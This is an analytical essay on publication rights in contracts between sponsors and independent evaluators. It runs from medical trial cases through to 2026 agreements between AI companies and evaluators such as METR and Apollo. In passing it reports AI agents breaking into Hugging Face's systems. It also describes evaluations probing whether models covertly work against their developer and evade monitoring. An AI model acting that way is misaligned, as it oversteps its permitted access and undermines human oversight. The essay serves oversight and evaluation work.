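A journal's promise to publish doesn't help researchers whose contract lets the sponsor stop them. By January 1995, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) had accepted and typeset a paper on thyroid drugs and scheduled its publication. The first author withdrew it twelve days before it was due to appear. Nearly seven years earlier, she had signed a contract that gave the maker of one of the drugs a veto over publication.

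### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the same journal, describes what happened. In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three rival products. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and both sides expected it to win. The contract treated all the data as confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. Dong assumed the clause was routine.

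By the end of 1990 she had found that all four products were equivalent. Her team estimated that consumers would save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions were for the generic form, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study and listed scores of supposed flaws, including failures to do things the study plan did not require. Two university investigations found only minor problems.

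The university's lawyers first told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble. Then Boots came up for sale, which raised the damages it might claim, and a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend her team in court. Company employees later published the team's data with a new analysis that reached the opposite conclusion. Boots's new owner, Knoll, dropped its opposition to publication only in November 1996, after a newspaper exposé and pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration. *JAMA* published the paper the following April, after a delay that Rennie puts at about seven years.

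Rennie was a deputy editor of *JAMA*, so he was not neutral. But he quotes the clause itself, and Knoll apologised in the same issue for blocking the paper, while still disputing its conclusions.

The university already had a rule against such vetoes. Sponsors could have 30 days to comment on a paper, and another 60 if they wanted to file a patent. Dong's contract contained a veto anyway because the university did not generally require central review of such contracts until 1993. An AI evaluator with a good publication policy could make the same mistake if its staff sign personal confidentiality agreements at a developer's office and nobody checks them.

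### Nancy Olivieri and the trials that stopped

Removing the veto is not enough if the sponsor can end the study. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials. A committee of inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) later examined both contracts. The contract for the randomised trial let Apotex control the data until a year after the trial ended, which university policy allowed. The contract for the long-term trial had no confidentiality clause. Both let Apotex end the trial at any time.

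In early 1996 Olivieri found signs in the long-term trial that the drug lost its effect over time. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. Apotex disputed the finding, ended both trials on 24 May and threatened legal action if she told anyone about the risk. The trial in which she found the risk had no confidentiality agreement, although Spurgeon refers to a broken one in *Report clears researcher who broke drug company agreement*. Apotex could still put pressure on her because it controlled the supply of the drug and could afford to sue.

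Neither the hospital nor the university gave Olivieri effective support until 1999. During the dispute, the university and Apotex agreed in principle that Apotex would donate $20 million to the university and another $10 million to the teaching hospitals.

An earlier review commissioned by the hospital blamed Olivieri for failing to report a second risk to the ethics board. CAUT's committee had documents that the earlier review lacked, and it concluded that the review had relied on false testimony. CAUT represents academics and might be expected to take her side, but the committee's three members worked without pay, according to CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*.

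In 2004 Olivieri and Apotex settled their defamation claims against each other. The CAUT Bulletin (2009) reports that the settlement required Apotex to pay her $800,000 and barred her from disparaging the company or the drug. A court had to order Apotex to comply, and Apotex then sued her again. A similar ban on disparagement in an AI evaluator's contract could remove much of the freedom that the publication clause gives it.

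### What trial agreements allow

In 2004 Mello and colleagues asked 122 US medical schools what terms they would accept from drug companies. Of the 107 that took part, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results, according to *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016). But half would let the company write the article, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. Mello and colleagues could not examine actual contracts, so their survey shows only what the schools said they would sign.

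Kasenda and colleagues read the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86%), the company had a right to reject papers or at least to review them, while 39 placed no limits on publication.

The 86% is consistent with the American survey because it includes companies that could only comment. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count vetoes and reviews separately, but the agreements were worded so ambiguously that they merged them. A researcher who signed one of these agreements may also have been unsure whether the company had a veto.

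Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the resulting papers did not mention the agreement. In another 25 papers, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the 25 protocols restricted publication.

The evidence that the restrictions kept results out of print is weaker. Researchers published 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without, but only 39 trials had no restrictions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The protocols are also more than twenty years old, and practice may have improved since.

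### Delays in British government research

Governments also commission research that can embarrass them. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), a retired appeal judge's inquiry for Sense about Science, found that British departments had delayed research, but found no recent evidence that they had suppressed it indefinitely. Witnesses told Sedley that contracts usually said permission to publish "shall not be unreasonably withheld", and that some required a month's notice.

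One contract, for a study of food banks, appeared to let the department block publication without giving reasons. A steering committee approved the study in June 2013. In July a minister denied that the government's benefit reforms were driving people to food banks. The department published the study in February 2014. The study found that problems with benefits were often a reason people used food banks. The department blamed quality checks for the delay, while the authors said that the first peer review had been positive.

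Sedley couldn't say how common such delays were. Ten of the 24 departments replied that it would cost too much to find out what research they had commissioned, so the inquiry relied mostly on cases that had reached the press.

Some witnesses feared that ministers would commission less research if they could not control its release. Sedley answered that departments with public research registers were among the most active in research. This is weak evidence, because a department that commissions a lot of research has more need of a register. Sedley recommended a central register and a commitment to prompt publication in every contract. A year later the government told the House of Lords that departments could already publish their research on the government's website, as Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017) records.

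### The agreement, clause by clause

Suppose an outside evaluator is about to run the hacking test under the plan it registered on 1 June. The table gives a weak and a strong version of each clause its contract with the developer needs.

| Clause | Weak version | Way round it | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator may publish with the developer's consent, which the developer will not unreasonably withhold. | The developer refuses and gives a reason. The evaluator must go to court to show that the reason is a bad one. | The evaluator must publish its report and every planned score within 60 days of the last run, whatever they show. |
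| Comments | The evaluator will address the developer's comments. | The developer sends 80 comments, then 80 more on the new draft. | The developer may comment once. The evaluator decides what to change and prints the developer's reply, if there is one. |
| Review period | The developer has a reasonable time to review the draft. | The review lasts until the next model is out. | The developer has 14 days. A new draft does not restart the clock. |
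| Redactions | The evaluator will not publish confidential information. | The developer declares the score confidential. | The developer may request removals only on listed grounds. The report marks each one, and the planned scores stay in. |
| Payment | The last instalment is due when the developer accepts the report. | The developer does not accept a report with a 63 in it. | The developer deposits the full fee with a third party, which pays the evaluator for completed work. |
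| Access | The developer may suspend access for operational reasons. | Maintenance begins after the second run and never ends. | Access continues until the planned runs are done. The developer may pause it only for a security emergency and must make up the lost days. |
| Early exit | Either side may leave at any time, and confidentiality continues. | The developer leaves, and the evaluator can't even say that a test began. | If either side leaves, the evaluator publishes within 14 days who left, the stated reason and all scores so far. |
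| Disputes | The courts settle disputes, and publication waits for the ruling. | The developer starts a case that it expects to lose. | A named arbitrator decides within seven days. The report appears on time, without any passage still in dispute. |
| The terms themselves | The agreement is confidential. | Readers assume that the evaluator was free to publish. | Both sides publish the agreement, including the fee, before the first run. |

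The strong deadlines let the evaluator finish its report within 60 days of the last run. If the evaluator delivers its draft 30 days after that run, the developer's comments arrive by day 44 and the arbitrator rules by day 51, which leaves nine days to finish the report. The University of California's limits could total 90 days, which is longer than the roughly eight weeks between one developer's model releases.

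The evaluator has to publish, but the comments clause gives the developer a chance to correct errors before anyone else sees them. A developer may reasonably worry that an incompetent evaluator will publish a bad report. These terms don't let it stop publication, but they do let it publish a reply in the same document. Sedley similarly recommended that departments should normally release poor research with a critique. A bad report does some harm even with a good reply, but a developer with a veto could block any unwelcome report by calling it bad.

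The contract should also bar the developer's employees from being co-authors. Two-thirds of the papers that Kasenda and colleagues found had at least one company employee as a co-author, including 14 of the 37 whose authors claimed unrestricted publication rights. A company can influence the text through an employee who is a co-author, without using any right to review it.

A closed list of grounds for redaction, such as security and trade secrets, works only if the scores are exempt from redaction. Otherwise the developer could dispute a score, and a clause sending disputes to arbitration would keep it out of the report until the arbitrator ruled. None of the possible grounds justifies removing a bare score.

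The evaluator also needs its own copy of every log, or the developer can cut off access to the evidence along with access to the model. An earlier survey of US medical schools by Duke Health researchers found that, at the median school, only 1% of agreements for multi-centre trials required that report authors have access to all the data. The evaluator should also publish before the developer, or at least on the same day, so that the developer can't publish its own account of the evaluator's data first, as Boots's employees did with somebody else's data.

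An exit clause can make a developer's withdrawal public, though it can't force the developer to finish the test. If the developer withdraws after two of three runs, with scores of 63 and 65, the evaluator publishes both scores and says that the third run is missing. Readers can then judge why the developer left.

Disputes need a quick ruling because even a strong legal position may not help a small organisation. Rennie argued that the University of California could have asked a judge to rule on Dong's contract. The idea went no further because the researchers expected a long court battle and feared having to fight any later lawsuit alone. The developer should therefore promise not to sue the evaluator for publishing what the agreement allows, and to pay the evaluator's legal costs if the developer sues anyway. The agreement should also override any other confidentiality or non-disparagement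 terms that the evaluator or its staff have signed.

Publishing the terms takes almost no effort and helps with most of the other clauses. Anyone can then see the deadline and notice when the evaluator misses it, and other evaluators can ask for the same terms. CAUT's committee wanted research funders to impose one rule on all universities because it worried that companies would otherwise take their trials to more lenient ones.

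### One agreement for every participant

Some testing programmes avoid this bargaining by giving every company the same terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, tests face recognition software from many developers. In NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, each participant acknowledges that the results will appear under its own name. NIST does not allow anonymous entries. The agreement for a separate NIST prize challenge used the same wording.

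NIST has not always been this strict. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) allowed anonymous participation. Participants in the first two of its three phases were to receive interim results in February and May, months before the public report. In *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), NIST also gave developers report cards after the first phase, on the day it opened submissions for the second.

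Early results help developers fix their software, but a company that sees a poor score may quit. A promise to name every participant means little if quitting takes the company's name off the list. An AI testing programme should therefore set a withdrawal deadline that falls before the developer learns any score. For the hacking test, the deadline could be when the developer nominates the checkpoint. If the programme gives developers interim scores, it should publish them too, perhaps after a short delay.

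NIST also limits repeated attempts. In several of its continuing face recognition tests, a developer may submit software at most once every four months. With about three entries a year, a developer has far less chance of getting a high score by luck than Meta had with the 27 variants it tested on Chatbot Arena.

The access clause matters less to NIST because developers send it their software. AI developers are unlikely to hand over a frontier model, so an evaluator usually works on the developer's servers and depends on the contract to keep its access.

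### Why an evaluator may not use its right

In the 1990s the American Thyroid Association debated whether to write to Knoll asking it to allow publication of Dong's study. One of the association's most distinguished members was a co-author, but he stayed away from the meeting, partly because the study's contract forbade him to discuss the work. Knoll provided more than 60% of the association's commercial sponsorship, and the members narrowly voted against sending the letter. Rennie suspected that the money had weakened the members' resolve, though he noted that other societies with Knoll's support had not raised the subject at all. At the same meeting, the association voted to write to drug companies in general, asking them to remove clauses like the one in the study's contract.

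An AI evaluator can face the same choice even if no one threatens it. Suppose one developer provides $3 million of its $5 million budget. Its staff think the developer is 90% likely to renew the contract after a mild report but only 60% likely after a harsh one. The harsh report therefore costs the evaluator an expected 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000. The evaluator may also lose access to the next model, which could matter more to its researchers than the money.

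The evaluator is unlikely to hide the score of 63 completely. It can instead put the score in an appendix, write in the summary that the model "shows some cyber capability", or spend another two months checking the result. It can do any of these without breaking the contract if it has a right to publish but no duty to.

Researchers sometimes delay publishing undesired results. Rennie cites a survey by Blumenthal and colleagues of about 2,100 life scientists. Almost 20% had delayed publication by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said that one purpose was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey can't show whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay.

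Researchers whose reports the British government had delayed told Sedley that they were less willing to take on such projects again. If AI evaluators react the same way, the ones who remain may be those who mind interference least.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Rennie suggested that medical societies might accept no more than 5% of their funding from any one sponsor. In the example above, the same limit would reduce the expected cost of a harsh report from $900,000 to $75,000. But the evaluator would need at least 20 funders, and there aren't 20 leading AI developers, so it would have to find most of its money elsewhere, such as from foundations or governments.

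In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a shared fund instead. Each leading developer would pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

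Having the fund pay the evaluator would remove the direct payment, but the developer would still control access to the model and could find reasons to reject a particular organisation. Members would have to agree in advance to admit whichever evaluator the fund sends, with exceptions only for real conflicts of interest. They should also have to publish every refusal. Developers could still influence the fund, particularly if they can stop contributing after a bad year. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the first money. Developers would have less influence if they committed to contribute for several years.

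In 2001 the British government and the mobile phone industry jointly funded a research programme on phones and health. An independent committee commissioned the studies, and Sedley praises it for handling a controversial subject well. After 11 years the programme found no link between mobile phone use and cancer, as the industry had hoped. The programme shows that companies will pay for research they don't control, but we can't tell from it how they would have reacted to bad news.

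A British review of biofuels was a harder test. In 2008 the government had committed to a rapid increase in biofuel use, and the chief scientists of two departments commissioned a review of the evidence, led by an outsider. The review recommended a slower increase and was still published within six months. But this was one review of a public policy, and no company had to open its systems to the reviewers.

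If the fund assigned evaluators by lottery from a qualified list, a harsh report would no longer reduce an evaluator's chance of returning to the same developer. But with only three organisations able to run a serious hacking test, each would meet the same developers repeatedly, and a developer could retaliate by making the next visit difficult. The fund would also need a separate list for each subject, so that the lottery didn't send a biology group to test hacking. Whenever the lottery picked a new team, that team would have to spend weeks learning how the developer's systems work.

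Neither remedy stops an evaluator's staff from hoping for jobs at the developer. Koivula and Tlaie list such hopes among the threats to independence, along with owning shares in the company. The agreement could require evaluators to disclose their shareholdings and to wait a year before joining a developer they have tested, but too long a wait would discourage talented people from becoming evaluators.

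An evaluator can protect itself without waiting for a fund by announcing that it publishes the planned scores from every test on a fixed schedule and accepts no contract that says otherwise. A developer then has less reason to take a harsh report personally, since it knew when it signed that the evaluator would have to publish. It may still hire a different evaluator next time, unless the others insist on the same terms.

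## What AI companies and evaluators agreed in 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks. A month later OpenAI agreed not to redact Apollo Research's findings merely because they were unfavourable. Evaluators had worked for years without such promises. But both companies can still remove confidential information, and the publicly known terms don't set a deadline for the report or cover what happens if the company ends the evaluation early.

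### Early work under company approval

METR did its first evaluations for AI companies informally and under non-disclosure agreements, and later said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. By August 2025 it was publishing detailed reports, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the one on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from that report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect the conclusions. Readers could not check this, but they knew from the list what kind of material was missing.

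OpenAI also chose which outside findings to repeat in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it reports them "where possible and relevant".

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. METR designed the assessment to run at regular intervals rather than at each release, so cancelling a release does not cancel the assessment.

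A pilot at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

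### A critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests for this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

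METR severely criticised the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%, so even an estimate of 49% would have counted as reassuring. Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR also thought the wording could have nudged employees towards lower answers, since one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see".

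METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed with the company's conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because the model had been public for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

Anthropic and METR had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review as well as a right to redact it, but it used neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions.

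So a developer with a veto may still allow harsh criticism to be published. The case is weaker evidence that a developer would allow a seriously damaging result to be published, because METR endorsed Anthropic's main claim and outsiders cannot count the reviews that companies have vetoed. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any time, that the review was under way. If METR had announced the review and it had never appeared, readers would have had good reason to suspect a very damaging result, as in the unravelling argument.

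METR could not show readers much of the evidence it had used. Anthropic had sent it a confidential supplement with an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and details of the survey. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, which included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of that report. METR found that some of what Anthropic told it privately pointed to a lower risk, but readers could not check this. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, and it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence out of its public report.

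METR shared a draft of its review with Anthropic on 14 April, which led Anthropic to plan corrections to its risk report. METR then wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections. The second version moves the complaint about the miscounted employee from the list of issues to a footnote and an appendix. METR (2026) published both versions on 8 May and recommended the first. If it had published only the second, the mistake would still have been on record, but readers who read only the summary could easily have missed it.

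### Pledges and negotiations

Demands for stronger terms grew after July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. METR and Redwood investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators rarely admit this kind of pressure, and no publication clause would have removed it.

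On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and for evaluators inside AI companies. He wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence", but that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

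Six days after the essay, the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions. Besides the editorial control and narrow redactions described earlier, the signatories wanted:

- evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, and that do no other significant business with them
- several evaluators at each company, free to tell the public where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff
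- direct communication with the company's board
- protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report
- the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories would benefit from these terms. The head of Transluce, an evaluation organisation, signed in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. The conditions put a time limit on the company's redactions but set no deadline for the final report, so the evaluator decides when to publish it.

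The negotiations that followed did not match the pledges at first. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two people said the measures under discussion also included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

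Anthropic answered that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of OpenAI's summer pilot had been more restrictive.

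On 14 October, METR published its own proposal to study three subjects at each developer: incidents inside the company and whether training hides signs of worse behaviour; whether the company's AI agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Reuters, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of its access.

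### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It puts evaluators in three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make redactions, which they can publicly challenge.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and nearly the access of an employee.

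METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at the time of the announcement. Six of its employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend.

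Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. METR has also promised to describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, Reuters reports in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

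SecureBio is in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This arrangement seems to conflict with SecureBio's published principles, under which it controls the text of its public reports. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, which is also a problem because the company SecureBio is judging will then decide whether to promote it. SecureBio may well write the same review regardless, but a published standard for promotion would remove readers' reason to doubt it.

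### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo gave the most detail about its terms. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. The team will publish two reports that cover methods, conclusions, limits and any questions it could not assess.

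OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule that Apollo can publish information based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

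Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI, which can confirm the story or decline to. The rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken, and a formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark. But interviews are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, and for those the rule gives OpenAI nearly a veto. Apollo's request may also reveal who talked, especially if only a few employees knew.

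OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to provide, poses a security risk or contains intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

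The public knows less about the terms of the other three agreements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training.

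Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other commercial business is meant for relationships like this one.

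### The terms compared

The table combines announcements by the companies and evaluators with press reports. "Not stated" means that no such term appears in these sources, but the contract may still contain one.

| | Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves publication | Anthropic | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, subject to redactions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
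| Permitted redactions | Not stated | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the evaluator disclose or dispute redactions? | Not stated | Both | It can explain their effect; right to dispute not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Staff interviews | Not stated | Anthropic encourages staff to share information; rules on publishing it not stated | Approved staff; publication needs an attestation or independent proof | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
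| Access | One chapter of a risk report | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | One training run | Model internals during training | Alignment tests after training |
| Early exit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Duty to publish | Not stated | Report planned; deadline not stated | Two reports planned; deadline not stated | Not stated | Some findings planned; deadline not stated | Not stated |

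METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the strong clauses in the previous section, particularly on vetoes and redactions. But no publicly known term would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after unfavorable results, or METR from taking a year to produce its report. If the contracts cover these points, the two sides could say so without revealing trade secrets.

Critics of the OpenAI agreements have focused on evaluators' access, which also affects what they can publish, since they can't report problems they never see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots.

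OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

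### The evidence that Anthropic removed

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff had worked on the assessment since 12 August, using interviews and unusually wide access to internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

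METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one missing part was the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outside experts therefore have no way to test METR's conclusion that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, which METR itself was not confident about.

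The same day, METR published a review of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. This review is better evidence than the May one that unfavourable conclusions can be published, because METR contradicted the company on a question that matters for safety when the company had strong commercial reasons to avoid bad publicity.

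Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR had studied.

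McCandlish also said that this work began before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, so the case does not test the October terms. Those terms may allow much narrower redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture among the categories for redaction. If the list ends there, Anthropic could not remove evidence just because it might help a competitor. But Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and much of the evidence about faster research presumably consists of such details. Anthropic could make clear what it may redact by publishing the full list before METR's first embedded report comes out.

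### The companies' reasons for control

The companies' main argument for withholding information is that it would expose trade secrets. This worry is plausible, because an evaluator who has worked inside one developer may later work inside a rival, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic withholds its model architecture for this reason, but says it generally tries to share even that, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it. It also fears that some information would help malicious actors.

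Evaluators can reduce these risks without giving up their right to publish. The METR team inside Anthropic works separately, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot access its work. When METR evaluates unreleased models, it uses codenames such as "playful-panda" in internal conversations and restricts the code for each evaluation to the people working on it (METR, 2026). These precautions are not perfect. In August, METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

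Precautions like these deal with leaks, but they don't answer McCandlish's objection to deliberate publication, because some facts about risk are also trade secrets.

Anthropic compares its approach to the supervision of large banks. Regulators station examiners inside these banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its regulator, whereas both AI companies choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

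METR is better protected from financial pressure than most evaluators. It says it is funded mainly by donations, accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and like every evaluator, it still needs their permission to get access.

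Anthropic also argues that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. A newcomer may well misread internal data, but that is a better reason to let Anthropic comment on a review than to let it approve one. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so it was not entirely new to the job.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, during the negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The three went public on 8 October.

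Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang argued that other employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

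OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations.

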